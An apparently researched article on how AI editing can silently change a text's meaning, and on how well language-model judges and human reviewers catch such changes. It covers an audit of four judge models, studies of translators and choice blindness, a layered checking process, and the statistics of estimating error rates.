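| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

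The totals vary because 36 of the 960 calls produced no usable answer. The percentage-point changes are based only on passages that the judge assessed under both conditions. No passage went against the trend, and every difference would have the same direction whatever the missing answers had been.

The bare edits, which change only one word or phrase, are closest to a light edit. GLM and Qwen missed only one of 152 between them, even without a checklist, while Gemma missed nearly half. The choice of judge therefore matters a great deal even for edits this small.

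Rewording the surrounding sentences made every judge more lenient, although the altered sentence was the same. The judges may have missed the one important difference among dozens of harmless ones, or they may have detected it but classed it as too small to matter in a passage with the same gist.

At least one false approval was of the latter kind. The planted change replaced "often" with "always" in a source's claim that "we often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit because the new word changed the claim, but approved the rewrite on the grounds that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" did not alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite, citing the change of frequency.

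Kaliutau also checked whether the judges' reasons contained the first word of the original phrase and the first word of its replacement. Both words appeared in the reasons for 26 of the 166 false approvals of rewrites, including 13 of Qwen's 27 but none of Gemma's 61. This doesn't prove that the judges recognised the changes, but it suggests that DeepSeek's answer was not an isolated case.

### What the checklist result leaves open

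With the basic prompt, the judge assessed only whether each version preserved the meaning. The checklist prompt listed specific things to check: facts, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and causes. It also set a stricter standard, under which "changed certainty" made a version unacceptable even if the gist was the same. It isn't clear from the audit whether the list or the stricter standard helped more. DeepSeek had already found the change involving "often" and "always" without the list, which suggests that the standard mattered.

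Side changes make the result harder to interpret. In the earlier review of 24 rewrites, 20 seemed to contain a change of meaning besides the planted one. A judge using the checklist might have rejected a rewrite because of one of these side changes and missed the planted change. The rejection would still be correct, but the judges may have detected fewer planted changes than the table implies.

The audit's biggest gap was the lack of a set of sound paraphrases. A judge that rejected every rewrite would have had no false approvals, but would be useless to an author. The only harmless versions in the audit were those with a different heading. GLM rejected eight of 77 of these with the checklist and four of 78 without it, while the other three judges accepted them all. Accepting a new heading is much easier than recognising that a thorough rewording has kept every claim. *Judge Reliability Harness*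 (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, uses both edits that should change the verdict and paraphrases that should not. Adding such paraphrases to the audit would fill the gap.

One annotator selected the planted changes, so the audit doesn't measure how many people would agree that each one matters. The planted difference was still clear in 22 of the 24 reviewed rewrites, but in one of them the next sentence gave an explicit exception to "always". Only one model wrote the rewrites, and each judge gave one answer per passage and condition. The exact percentages may not hold for other models or texts, but all four judges showed the same pattern, which makes the overall effect fairly convincing.

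### Writing a better prompt for a judge

The audit suggests giving a judge pairs of sentences instead of whole passages. In Kaliutau's rewrites, the altered sentence was a word-for-word copy of the one in the bare edit. A judge that saw only that sentence and its source would have had one small difference to consider. The judge may still need the neighbouring sentences for context, and someone must check separately for missing sentences.

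The judge should receive each pair in both orders, without labels that reveal which text is the source, as in Belem and colleagues' comparisons of certainty. If the two verdicts conflict, the author should read the pair, because the conflict doesn't show which verdict is right. Kaliutau's audit kept the order the same across conditions, so it doesn't show how much swapping it would have helped.

It is also better to ask about each commitment than whether the meaning is the same. For the valve sentence, the prompt could ask whether each version states the benefit as certain, which pumps it covers and whether it gives any conditions. Software can then compare the answers. Given what Hasan and colleagues found, the questions should be phrased positively, and the right answer should sometimes be "yes" and sometimes "no", so that a judge that tends to agree can't do well just by saying "yes".

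The judge should quote the words that changed before giving a verdict. Software can then check that the quotations occur in the two texts, and can overrule the judge if the quotations show a change in a negation, hedge or quantifier. For example, an edit could not be approved automatically if the judge had quoted "often" and "always". The software can also give the judge a list of changed words so that it doesn't have to find them.

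A prompt along these lines might read:

> Compare text A with text B. Quote every word or phrase that differs in meaning. For each one, say whether B's claim is stronger, weaker, opposite or simply different. Check negation, certainty, quantity, conditions, and who did what to whom. Report small changes too. If you are unsure, say so.

Small changes to such a prompt can affect the verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks and found that rewording the prompt nearly always reduced agreement more than rerunning the same prompt did. An organisation that has tested one prompt should therefore keep using that exact wording, and repeat the test if it changes the prompt or the model.

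High agreement with people can also be misleading. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a GPT-5 judge agreed with human annotators 94 percent of the time on whether edits had preserved the meaning of test questions. But in a larger sample, it judged that only five of 2,400 edits had failed to do so. When nearly every edit is harmless, a judge that approves everything will also agree with people most of the time. If GPT-5 approved nearly all the edits that people checked, most of the disagreements were probably over changes of meaning that people noticed and GPT-5 missed.

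### Whether a model should check its own edits

An author might ask the assistant that made an edit to check it. Whether this works probably depends on what caused the error. If the model swapped two nouns while generating a sentence, it could detect the mistake when checking the result. But if it treats "often" and "always" as nearly interchangeable, it is likely to miss that it substituted one for the other.

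In Kaliutau's audit, Gemma 4 31B both wrote the rewrites and judged them. It approved 79 percent of its own rewrites, the highest rate of the four judges. But it also had the highest approval rate for the bare edits, which it had not written, at 45 percent. DeepSeek, which wrote none of the rewrites, approved 78 percent of them. Gemma therefore seems to be a lenient judge in general, and the audit doesn't show that it favours its own work. To test that, researchers would need several models to judge both their own edits and one another's.

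Until someone does this, using a different model is a sensible precaution, provided it is a good judge. If only one model is available, the author can at least start a new conversation and supply just the two texts, leaving out the model's earlier explanation of the edit. A different model may still be too lenient. Even with the checklist, Gemma approved 24 percent of the altered rewrites, about the same share as GLM approved without it.

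## How well human reviewers catch changed meanings

Most checking processes end with a person who reads the edited text or decides what to do about changes that software has flagged. No published study seems to have counted how many reversed sentences authors find when an AI assistant edits their writing. The closest evidence comes from translation, where researchers have planted errors in machine output and counted how many of them people fix. In the most realistic of these experiments, professional translators working without help fixed two reversed statements only 58 percent of the time.

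### Professional translators and 13 planted errors

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied post-editing, the human correction of machine-translated text. In the main part of the study, 24 professional translators corrected translations of the same 51 short documents, a mix of medical abstracts and social media posts. Half worked from English into Italian and half into Dutch. They could see the English original next to the translation, and nearly all had more than two years' experience.

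The researchers had planted 13 serious errors in the translations. One removed the "no" from the medical finding "No significant differences were found", and another inverted the meaning of a verb. Others included wrong numbers, names and acronyms.

There were four groups of six translators. One group saw plain text, and the other three saw highlights on suspect words. In the first of these three, the highlights marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed. In the second, the highlights came from the metric xCOMET. In the third, they marked words where the translation model's uncertainty was high. The table gives the percentage of translators in each group who fixed an error.

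| Planted error | No highlights | Highlights from other translators | Highlights from xCOMET | Highlights from model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed negation | 50 | 33 | 50 | 33 |
| Inverted verb | 67 | 83 | 83 | 67 |
| Wrong number | 67 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Swapped numbers | 17 | 50 | 67 | 33 |
| Wrong name | 50 | 83 | 83 | 67 |
| Added material | 100 | 100 | 50 | 83 |
| All 13 errors | 44 | 63 | 60 | 60 |

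Each group had six translators, so one person can change a figure by about 17 percentage points, and a single row means little. Across all 13 errors, the translators with highlights had a fix rate 16 to 19 percentage points higher than those without.

Translators fixed the two inversions at the same rate, 58 percent, without highlights (7 of 12 cases) and with them (21 of 36). All of the overall gain came from the other 11 errors, where the rate rose from about 41 to 61 percent. Two errors are too few to show that highlights don't help with inversions in general. Even if the 12 unaided cases were independent, the true rate without highlights could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 85 percent.

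The unaided rate of 44 percent is low partly because of four wrong acronyms. Without highlights, nobody fixed three of them and only one person fixed the fourth. Excluding the acronyms raises the unaided rate to 61 percent and the rates with highlights to between 70 and 74 percent. Authors would probably recognise a wrong acronym in their own text, so the rates that exclude acronyms are a better guide to light editing.

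Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast the translators worked and how much they improved the text.

### What the highlights changed

The highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators who had those highlights still failed to correct 40 percent of the errors.

Two of the three kinds of highlight marked the passage with the missing negation in both languages, but 7 of the 12 translators who saw them did not correct the error. A highlight can only mark words that are in the translation, and the "no" was missing. If the highlight fell on the words for "significant differences", a translator could have compared them with the English, found that they matched, and left the passage unchanged. This explanation is a guess, but it suggests that a reviewer of a light edit needs to see deleted words as well as new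 ones.

The highlights also marked a lot of correct text. They covered 12 to 20 percent of the text, and the translators changed only 20 to 37 percent of what the highlights covered. One translator called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Most said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

That opinion is hard to reconcile with the higher correction rates. The translators may not have noticed the highlights' influence, or the groups with highlights may have included more careful people. Sarti and colleagues balanced the groups for speed but not for thoroughness.

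Highlights may also change how much people edit. Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without them, while translators into Dutch changed a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may partly explain the difference. But only three people in each language worked without highlights, so their personal habits could account for much of it. If highlights do prompt some people to change more, they could lead a reviewer of a light edit to rewrite sentences that were already right.

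Reviewers might also pay less attention to text without highlights. xCOMET did not highlight the added material in either language. All six unaided translators fixed that error, but only three of the six who saw xCOMET's highlights did. However, xCOMET also did not highlight two of the wrong acronyms in either language, and translators who saw its highlights fixed those slightly more often than unaided translators. The risk is plausible, but these numbers are too small to confirm it.

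### Reversals of one or two words

In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) tested reversals more directly. They gave 25 Portuguese excerpts with English translations to each of 40 people proficient in both languages. The participants had to say whether each translation contained an accuracy error and, if so, whether it was minor or major.

The full set had 50 excerpts, 30 of them with sound translations. Ten translations contained critical errors from a WMT dataset, such as invented or untranslated content. In the other ten, the researchers changed one or two words to reverse the meaning, for instance by replacing "benefits" with "harms".

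The participants usually noticed the WMT errors, though some rated them as minor. They often missed the reversals completely, and rated some of those they noticed as minor. Briakou and colleagues suggest that an invented phrase is easy to see because it makes one text longer than the other. Replacing "benefits" with "harms" leaves the length almost the same, so a reader has to compare the words themselves.

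A reviewer may miss a change of meaning, or may notice it but call it minor. Clearer definitions of severity could help only with the second problem.

Some participants also saw highlights marking phrases that differed in meaning between the two texts, and they found significantly more of the reversals. The highlights did not significantly change how many WMT errors people found, or the share of their major-error reports that were correct.

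Several differences could explain why highlights helped with reversals here but not in the study of professionals. Briakou and colleagues' highlights marked the corresponding phrases in both texts, so a reader could see what each phrase had become. Their participants only had to judge the translations, while the professionals also had to correct them. Also, 40 percent of the excerpts contained a planted error, so looking closely was more often worthwhile. Neither study separated these causes. Paired highlights are the closer of the two designs to a list of changes showing the old and new wording side by side.

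In another experiment, Briakou and colleagues tested subtler differences, such as replacing "the title of executive producer" with "a senior role". Twelve bilingual people worked on English and French, and another twelve on English and Spanish. Highlights improved their accuracy, although the researchers used a lenient threshold for significance (p = 0.1). Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), also rose, from 0.51 to 0.66 for French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for Spanish. Annotators could agree more simply because they all follow the same highlights, right or wrong, but the gain in accuracy suggests that this was not the only reason.

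Participants in the test of reversals liked the highlights more than the professional translators had, and rated their usefulness 3.9 out of 5 on average. Some complained of many false alarms, and some worried that relying on highlights would make them less alert to errors elsewhere.

### Whether fluent text hides errors

A common explanation for missed errors is that people relax when a text reads well. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared two groups of Japanese university students who corrected translations of the same 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. In a 2014 study, 43 students corrected the output of Google's older statistical system. For the 2019 paper, 28 students corrected the output of its more fluent neural system.

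| | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the translation | 31 | 10 |
| Share that students corrected (%) | 77.7 | 68 |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students who worked on the better translation corrected a smaller share of its errors, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their final text still had fewer than half as many errors, because the translation had fewer to begin with.

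Yamada argues that neural systems make the kinds of mistakes that people make, which are harder for students to spot. But the neural system may also have removed the easy errors and left the hard ones. The same two sentences gave students the most trouble with both systems. One was about Apple's Gil Amelio, who "turned to NeXT Computer", which the neural system translated as him moving there. Most students left this mistake uncorrected, and the sentence accounted for 38 percent of all the errors that students failed to correct. They might have missed it just as often in a clumsy translation.

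The students were also working from a foreign language, and Yamada attributes some of their failures to limited English. For example, they noticed that something was wrong with another sentence but replaced the error with a different one. This should happen less in light editing, because a reviewer who notices a changed claim can restore the original wording.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) offers some support for the idea that polish discourages editing. Researchers edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They thought the AI-written abstracts were closer to ready for submission, intended to change them less, and were more confident in their edits to them. Frequent users of AI did not edit AI-written text differently from people who had used AI less.

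The AI-written abstracts may have needed less work, so this doesn't show that the editors overlooked errors. None of these studies tested the effect of fluency directly, which would mean putting the same error in a smooth sentence and a clumsy one and counting how many people found each.

It is also unclear how often fluent errors mislead readers outside experiments. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, used software to look for translations that read well but had the wrong meaning. For example, one neural system turned a sentence about crows teaching their young into a remark about going to bed. Such translations made up less than 2 percent of the output of each of the 36 systems tested, and were more common in neural systems.

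The software used word overlap and embeddings to count only translations that were very far from the right meaning, so it would have missed most sentences that had only lost a "not". Martindale and colleagues leave open how often fluent errors mislead people, but a plausible reversal of meaning is probably more dangerous than an absurd remark about bedtime.

### Reading only the new version

Someone who checks a light edit by reading only the edited text has to notice errors without the original for comparison. Koponen and Salmi (2015), in *On the correctness of machine translation*, put 48 translation students in this position. The students corrected Finnish machine translations of two English newspaper articles without seeing the English. Of the sentences they edited, 49.8 percent ended up with the right meaning.

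Those translations were far worse than a current assistant would produce, with only 6 of 120 sentences fully correct. The students could usually tell that something was wrong, even when they couldn't work out what the sentence should have said. The few errors they didn't notice are the most relevant to light editing.

One article described research on what happens when people "are given unlimited cheap or free calls". The translation reduced this to "are called". Several students tried to repair the rest of the sentence, which was obviously broken, but none changed that phrase, because nothing about it looked wrong. The students also marked 66 sentences as needing no correction, and nine of those had the wrong meaning.

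They also edited 273 sentences that already had the right meaning, and 60 of these had the wrong meaning afterwards. So a reviewer who improves an edited text without looking at the source may introduce new changes of meaning.

Koponen and Salmi had no comparison group that could see the English original, but they cite an experiment in which Mitchell and colleagues compared people editing translated forum posts with and without the original. Both groups produced similarly fluent and comprehensible text, but those without the original preserved less of the meaning. A direct comparison therefore supports one explanation for missed errors, that reviewers cannot see the original.

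Reviewers who can see the source text can still miss errors if they accept the machine's wording too readily. Picinini and Ueffing (2017), in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, studied one translator who corrected machine translations of eBay product descriptions into Portuguese. A second expert then produced an ideal version. The first translator had left 270 of the machine's errors in 14,986 words, or 18 per 1,000. Picinini and Ueffing's rule of thumb for high quality is no more than two per 1,000 words.

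In some of these errors, a single small word changed the meaning. One description included a promise to save consumers money "by reducing the operating costs". The translation left out "by", so it seemed to mean that saving consumers money would reduce the costs. This reversed cause and effect, but the sentence still sounded reasonable.

Picinini and Ueffing call these "bias errors" because they think the machine's suggestion influenced the translator. They tried to exclude places where the translator had stopped working carefully by looking for long stretches with few changes. They counted the errors one translator left, but without a translation from scratch for comparison, they could not tell how many the machine's wording caused.

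*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examines people editing AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. They often left subtle errors in place, and the draft's wording seemed to influence what they wrote. One participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup". The video showed only a red sauce, but the AI system had taken "chili sauce" from the video's online description, which the participant couldn't see. A reviewer who can't see the evidence for a detail may replace it with an unsupported one.

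### Attention when a word changes

Reading experiments help explain why small changes are easy to miss even when someone has read both versions. In a typical experiment, people read a short text, then read it again with one word changed, and say whether they noticed a difference. Whether they notice depends largely on whether the word was in focus, meaning that the sentence presented it as the main point. For example, "It was the engineer who resigned" puts the engineer in focus, while "The engineer resigned on Friday" doesn't.

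*Good enough processing*, a review of research on how thoroughly people read, describes an experiment in which a changed word was harder to detect when the original was not the focus of the sentence and the replacement had a related meaning. *Focus, Newness and Their Combination* cites several studies in which people were more likely to notice a change to a focused word.

Focus also helps people notice a false statement in a single reading. Many people miss the error in the claim that Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark, although in the Bible it was Noah. According to *Hungarian Structural Focus*, Bredart and Modolo found that more people noticed the mistake when the sentence put the name in focus, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark".

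The words that matter most in light editing are often not the focus of the sentence. In "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", the main point is the mistake, and "often" is a minor detail. If an assistant changes "often" to "always", it replaces a minor detail with a closely related word. The same is true of changing "may" to "will". The reading experiments described here therefore suggest that changes to hedges and quantifiers are among the easiest to miss, though the experiments did not test those words specifically.

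People in these experiments had to rely on memory because they couldn't see the first version while they read the second. A reviewer with both texts can look back, but only after something seems wrong. Listing the changed words separately avoids this problem because it draws attention to each change, however minor the word was in its sentence.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Briakou and colleagues point out that critical errors are rare in good translations, and that people may miss them when reading quickly. This concern is reasonable, but they did not test it by varying the number of errors. In their experiment, errors were common and participants knew to look for them. Someone checking a light edit may read hundreds of sound sentences before reaching one whose meaning has been reversed. If rarity matters as much as Briakou and colleagues suspect, detection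 rates from such experiments are higher than reviewers would achieve in ordinary use.

### Authors checking their own text

In the closest study of authors, Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit each AI paragraph until it reflected their political opinion. The writers made changes in only 23 percent of cases, and most were small.

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether warnings would help in a second experiment with 669 writers. Some saw a message about how AI tends to change people's writing, for instance by making their political opinions seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge it before editing the paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI version or preferred it. A general notice that an assistant may change the meaning is therefore unlikely to make authors check much more carefully.

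The researchers didn't plant any reversals of meaning, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the writers missed. Some writers may have left a paragraph alone because they liked it. The researchers conclude that human review is at best a weak safeguard against text that sounds more opinionated. That is fair for gradual shifts of tone, but a writer who would accept a slightly stronger opinion might still object immediately to the opposite opinion.

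Other experiments suggest that people don't always object. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for cases where people fail to notice that someone has altered their earlier choice. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), participants filled in a paper survey of moral opinions, and the researchers used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of two. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers.

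Detection rates vary widely between such experiments. In *Depolarizing American voters*, voters corrected only 12 percent of the altered answers in an experiment on paper but 41 percent in one on a computer. The researchers suggest that people found an error more plausible on a computer, because computers malfunction more often than paper does. If so, writers may be more alert when they know that their assistant makes mistakes.

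The rate was higher still in *Self-delivered misinformation*, where participants corrected 61 percent of 161 altered answers. But each person had three altered answers, and 72 percent of people missed at least one. Most of those who made corrections didn't suspect interference and assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. An author could likewise correct a reversed sentence as their own slip, without wondering what else the assistant had changed.

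Caring about the subject may not help much either. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes an experiment in which researchers altered choices that were more or less relevant to the participants. Among 87 adolescents, 11.1 percent noticed changes to highly relevant choices at the time, and 9.5 percent noticed changes to less relevant ones. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

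The participants in all these experiments had no copy of their original answers, whereas an author checking an edit can keep the source. Choosing a point on a scale also takes less thought than writing a sentence, so people may remember their choice less well.

Besides knowing what they meant, authors know their subject, unlike the translators who left the wrong acronyms in place. They also have a stronger reason to look for false claims than people in an experiment do, because any they miss will appear under their names.

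There are also reasons to expect authors to do worse than translators at catching changed meanings. Authors read their intended meaning into the text and may skim an argument they already know. A translator has to work through each sentence of the original, while an author may see no need to reread it. Authors have also asked for better prose, and may be too pleased with it to question a claim that has become more confident.

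Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on how authors check. If they compare each changed phrase with its source, knowing what they meant should give them an advantage, especially for reversals. If they only read through the new version, familiarity could easily cancel that advantage. The advantage is probably smaller for hedges, because an author may not remember choosing "suggests" over "shows", or may be happy with either. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by planting the same reversals in edits of people's own writing and of other people's, and comparing how many the reviewers catch.

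## Putting the checks together and testing them

Combining the checks makes sense because they fail in different ways. A word list misses swapped roles, a language model judge may rate a changed "often" as minor, and a reviewer can overlook both. The order also matters, since each check determines how much work is left for the next.

### The steps in order

1. The person responsible for the text decides which changes of meaning it can tolerate.
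2. The prompt limits the assistant to the corrections the text needs.
3. Software lists every difference between the source and the edited text, including missing sentences.
4. A word list, a language model judge or both compare each changed sentence with its source and flag suspicious pairs.
5. A person reads each flagged pair and either keeps the edit or restores the source.
6. A person also reads a random sample of the changed sentences without flags.

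Limiting the edit keeps the list short, and the list lets the judge work on sentence pairs instead of whole passages. In the fifth step, the reviewer needs to see the source next to the edit, as Kaliutau also recommends. The sixth step is the only one that shows what the automatic checks miss.

An author with one document can skip much of this. A light edit usually makes few enough changes for the author to read them all, so flags and samples are unnecessary. The short version is:

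1. Keep a copy of the source, and note anything that must not change, such as a dose or a carefully chosen hedge.
2. Ask only for corrections, and tell the assistant to keep existing hedges.
3. Compare the two files with software, and read every change beside the original sentence.
4. If a change is doubtful, restore the original sentence and correct it by hand.

If the list is too long to read, the author can give the sentence pairs and a checklist to a different model and start with whatever it flags.

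An organisation usually edits too much text for anyone to read every change, but some sentences should go to a person even without a flag, such as those that state doses, deadlines or legal duties. Reviewers may not know what the author meant, so they should be able to ask the author as well as keep the edit or restore the original. The organisation should write down the tolerance for each kind of text and the exact prompt, model and checker it uses, and test the process again if it changes any of them. If the sample of unflagged sentences contains an inversion, staff should look for the same error in other texts edited the same way.

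### What translation standards require

Translation companies already follow written rules for checking machine output. One such standard, ISO 18587 (International Organization for Standardization, 2017), defines revision as examining a translation against the source text for its "suitability for the agreed purpose", so reading only the translation would not count as revision.

The standard covers both full and light post-editing, but it uses "light" in a different sense from "light edit". Light post-editing aims only to make a text comprehensible, not to match a human translation. Even so, the post-editor must ensure that nothing is added or left out, according to Nunziatini and Marg's (2020) comparison of guidelines, *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels*.

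Post-editors who follow the standard also keep as much of the machine's output as possible, which saves time in translation. In AI editing, the same rule would protect the AI's changes, so a reviewer of a light edit should instead keep as much of the author's wording as possible.

Nunziatini and Marg, of the translation company Welocalize, agree with each client which types of error are acceptable and how many minor and major ones are allowed. A linguist then marks the errors in the text or a sample of it, and the total determines whether it passes. Adding up errors suits small changes of emphasis, but a single inverted dose should fail a document whatever the total. Nunziatini and Marg also measure how much each post-editor changes, and investigate unusually high or low figures. ISO 18587 doesn't specify how many people should check a text, but many clients require a separate review after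 post-editing.

The standard is being revised. Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an article for the Association of Translation Companies, reports that the new version will put more emphasis on customers' requirements and risk assessment. Crossley expected it in October 2026, but a draft was open for public comment until 11 November, according to the German standards institute DIN (2026). DIN's contents list for the draft includes annexes on whether a text is suitable for this kind of translation, on generative AI and on automatic quality estimation. The draft still covers only translation, so organisations that edit within one language would have to adapt its rules.

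### A worked example

Suppose an assistant has changed 1,000 sentences and inverted the meaning of 10 of them. A checker flags 90 percent of the inverted sentences and 5 percent of the other 990. It raises about 59 flags, of which 9 are correct and 50 are false alarms. A reviewer compares all 59 flagged sentences with their originals and corrects 70 percent of the 9 inversions, or about 6.

About four inversions remain. The checker missed one of them, and the reviewer looked at the other three and let them pass. In general, if N is the number of inversions, d the share that the checker finds and r the share of those that the reviewer corrects:

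inversions left = N × (1 − d × r)

The 70 percent is an assumption and may be too high, because professional translators with highlights to help them fixed two planted inversions only 58 percent of the time. In the table, only one figure changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Flags to read | Inversions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 3.7 |
| Checker finds 100% of inversions | 60 | 3.0 |
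| Checker finds 50% | 55 | 6.5 |
| Checker wrongly flags 1% of sound sentences | 19 | 3.7 |
| Checker wrongly flags 20% | 207 | 3.7 |
| Reviewer corrects 90% of flagged inversions | 59 | 1.9 |
| Reviewer corrects 50% | 59 | 5.5 |
| Assistant inverts 5 sentences instead of 10 | 54 | 1.9 |

Even with a perfect checker, three inversions would remain, because the reviewer would still miss 30 percent of them. If the reviewer instead caught 90 percent of the flagged inversions, about two would remain. The same would be true if the edit inverted half as many sentences. With these figures, a more restrained edit and a better review of the flagged pairs would help most.

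A second reviewer would help more than a second checker. If another person read the same 59 pairs separately and also caught 70 percent of the inversions in them, the two reviewers would together catch 91 percent, leaving 1.8 inversions undetected. Suppose the organisation instead adds a checker that finds 70 percent of inversions and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound sentences. If the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated, they would together find 97 percent of the inversions but raise about 153 flags. The single reviewer would have over twice as much to read, and 3.2 inversions would still go undetected.

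False alarms do not directly affect the number of inversions left, but they take up the reviewer's time and probably attention. If checking 207 flags tired the reviewer so much that the correction rate fell from 70 to 50 percent, 5.5 inversions would remain. The problem gets worse when inversions are rare. With one inversion in 1,000 sentences, the checker would still raise about 51 flags, and at most one would be true.

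The checker mainly saves work. If the reviewer compared all 1,000 pairs and still corrected 70 percent of the inversions, three would remain, slightly fewer than with the checker. But at a minute per pair, that would take nearly 17 hours instead of one, and few people could concentrate for that long.

Sampling the unflagged sentences is more useful for measuring the checker than for correcting this one text. About 940 sentences have no flag, and only one of them is inverted, so a sample of 100 has about an 11 percent chance of including it. Samples of 100 sentences from each of 30 such texts would contain about three missed inversions, enough to show that the checker is missing some.

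### Estimating the rate in one's own texts

An organisation can estimate its rate of inversion by drawing sentences at random from edited documents and comparing each with its source. The sample should cover many documents, because sentences in one document may share the same problem. If the organisation publishes the rate, it should state whether it sampled from all sentences or only from those the assistant changed.

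If a reviewer finds no inversions in n sentences, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, or 1 percent for 300 sentences. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 sentences without an inversion would be about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

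It takes a larger sample to estimate the rate itself. For an expected rate p and a margin of error E, the number of sentences needed for 95 percent confidence is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

Estimating an inversion rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 sentences, which would contain about 15 inversions. Estimating a rate of 0.1 percent to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 15,000 sentences.

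Margins of error can be misleading for rare events. *MAPS* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents in several languages, gives a margin of at most 2.2 percentage points for a manual check of 2,000 translated items. The margin is that wide only when the rate being measured is 50 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, checking 2,000 sentences would give a margin of about 0.4 points, which is still nearly half the rate itself.

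The calculations so far assume that the reviewer notices every inversion in the sample. A reviewer who notices 70 percent will report a true rate of 1 percent as 0.7 percent on average. If that reviewer finds none in 300 sentences, the upper bound is about 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials that report no side effects, advising readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were.

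It is tempting to save work by estimating the rate from the checker's flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction for a checker's errors. If F is the share of sentences that the checker flags, d the share of inversions it finds and f the share of sound sentences it wrongly flags:

true rate = (F − f) / (d − f)

In the example, F is 5.85 percent, and the formula correctly gives 1 percent. But the result is accurate only if the organisation knows the false alarm rate very precisely. If it used 4 percent instead of the true 5 percent, the formula would give 2.2 percent, and if it used 6 percent, the result would be negative.

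The correction also becomes unstable when the checker is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. The error rates should come from sentences sampled in the same way as those in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about finding rule-breaking posts online. A checker that misses most errors may also flag nothing, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that this reveals little about the true rate of errors.

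### Using two reviewers to estimate what both missed

Two people who check the same sentences separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the method in the 1970s for proofreaders. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and c of those are the same, the total is approximately:

total = a × b / c

Suppose two reviewers compare 1,500 edited sentences with their sources. The first finds 12 inversions and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first also found. The first reviewer therefore caught 80 percent of the second's finds. If that rate holds for all the inversions, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, or 1 percent of the sentences. Together the reviewers found 14, so about one is still missing.

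The reviewers must work independently. If they discuss the text, or both rely on the same highlights, they will tend to find and miss the same errors, and the estimate will be too low. Afterwards, they need to agree on which of the errors they reported are real, because false alarms that only one of them raised would inflate the estimate.

Reviewers who work separately may still miss the same difficult errors. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* notes that Pólya's formula underestimates the remaining errors if some are harder to find than others. Suppose a text has ten obvious inversions and ten subtle ones, and each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each obvious inversion and a 20 percent chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each reviewer finds 11, including 8.5 that the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 14, which implies that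 together they missed less than one, when they actually missed between six and seven.

In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) warned that a model that assumes one fixed chance of detection can be "extremely misleading" for this reason. Separate estimates for negations, hedges and swapped roles would reduce the problem, but each would be based on fewer errors.

If the reviewers have no finds in common, the formula divides by zero, as Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* points out. This could easily happen with rare inversions. A common variant, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, always gives an answer, but with such small numbers the answer will be rough.

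Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved a limit on the likely error in Pólya's estimate. If two reviewers each find 70 percent of errors, this limit guarantees an estimate within 20 percent of the true total, 95 percent of the time, only if there are at least about 11,500 errors. The limit is very conservative, and with 15 inversions the estimate would typically be off by only one or two if the reviewers really were independent. Still, the method is more reliable for showing that a single reviewer's count is too low than for showing that no errors remain.

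### Testing with planted errors

Planting errors is a quicker way to measure detection, because whoever inserts them knows where they are. The same test can measure what share of the planted errors a checker, a reviewer or the whole process finds. Measuring how often an assistant makes such errors requires a sample of real edits.

The detection rate measured in a test can depend heavily on the mix of planted errors. Without highlights, translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues fixed anywhere from none to all of the planted errors, depending on the type. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of inversions but only 50 percent of strengthened hedges. A test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 70 percent. If real edits contain nine strengthened hedges for every inversion, the reviewer's actual rate would be 54 percent. The mix of planted errors should therefore match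 the mix found in the organisation's own sample, and the report should also give the detection rate for each type.

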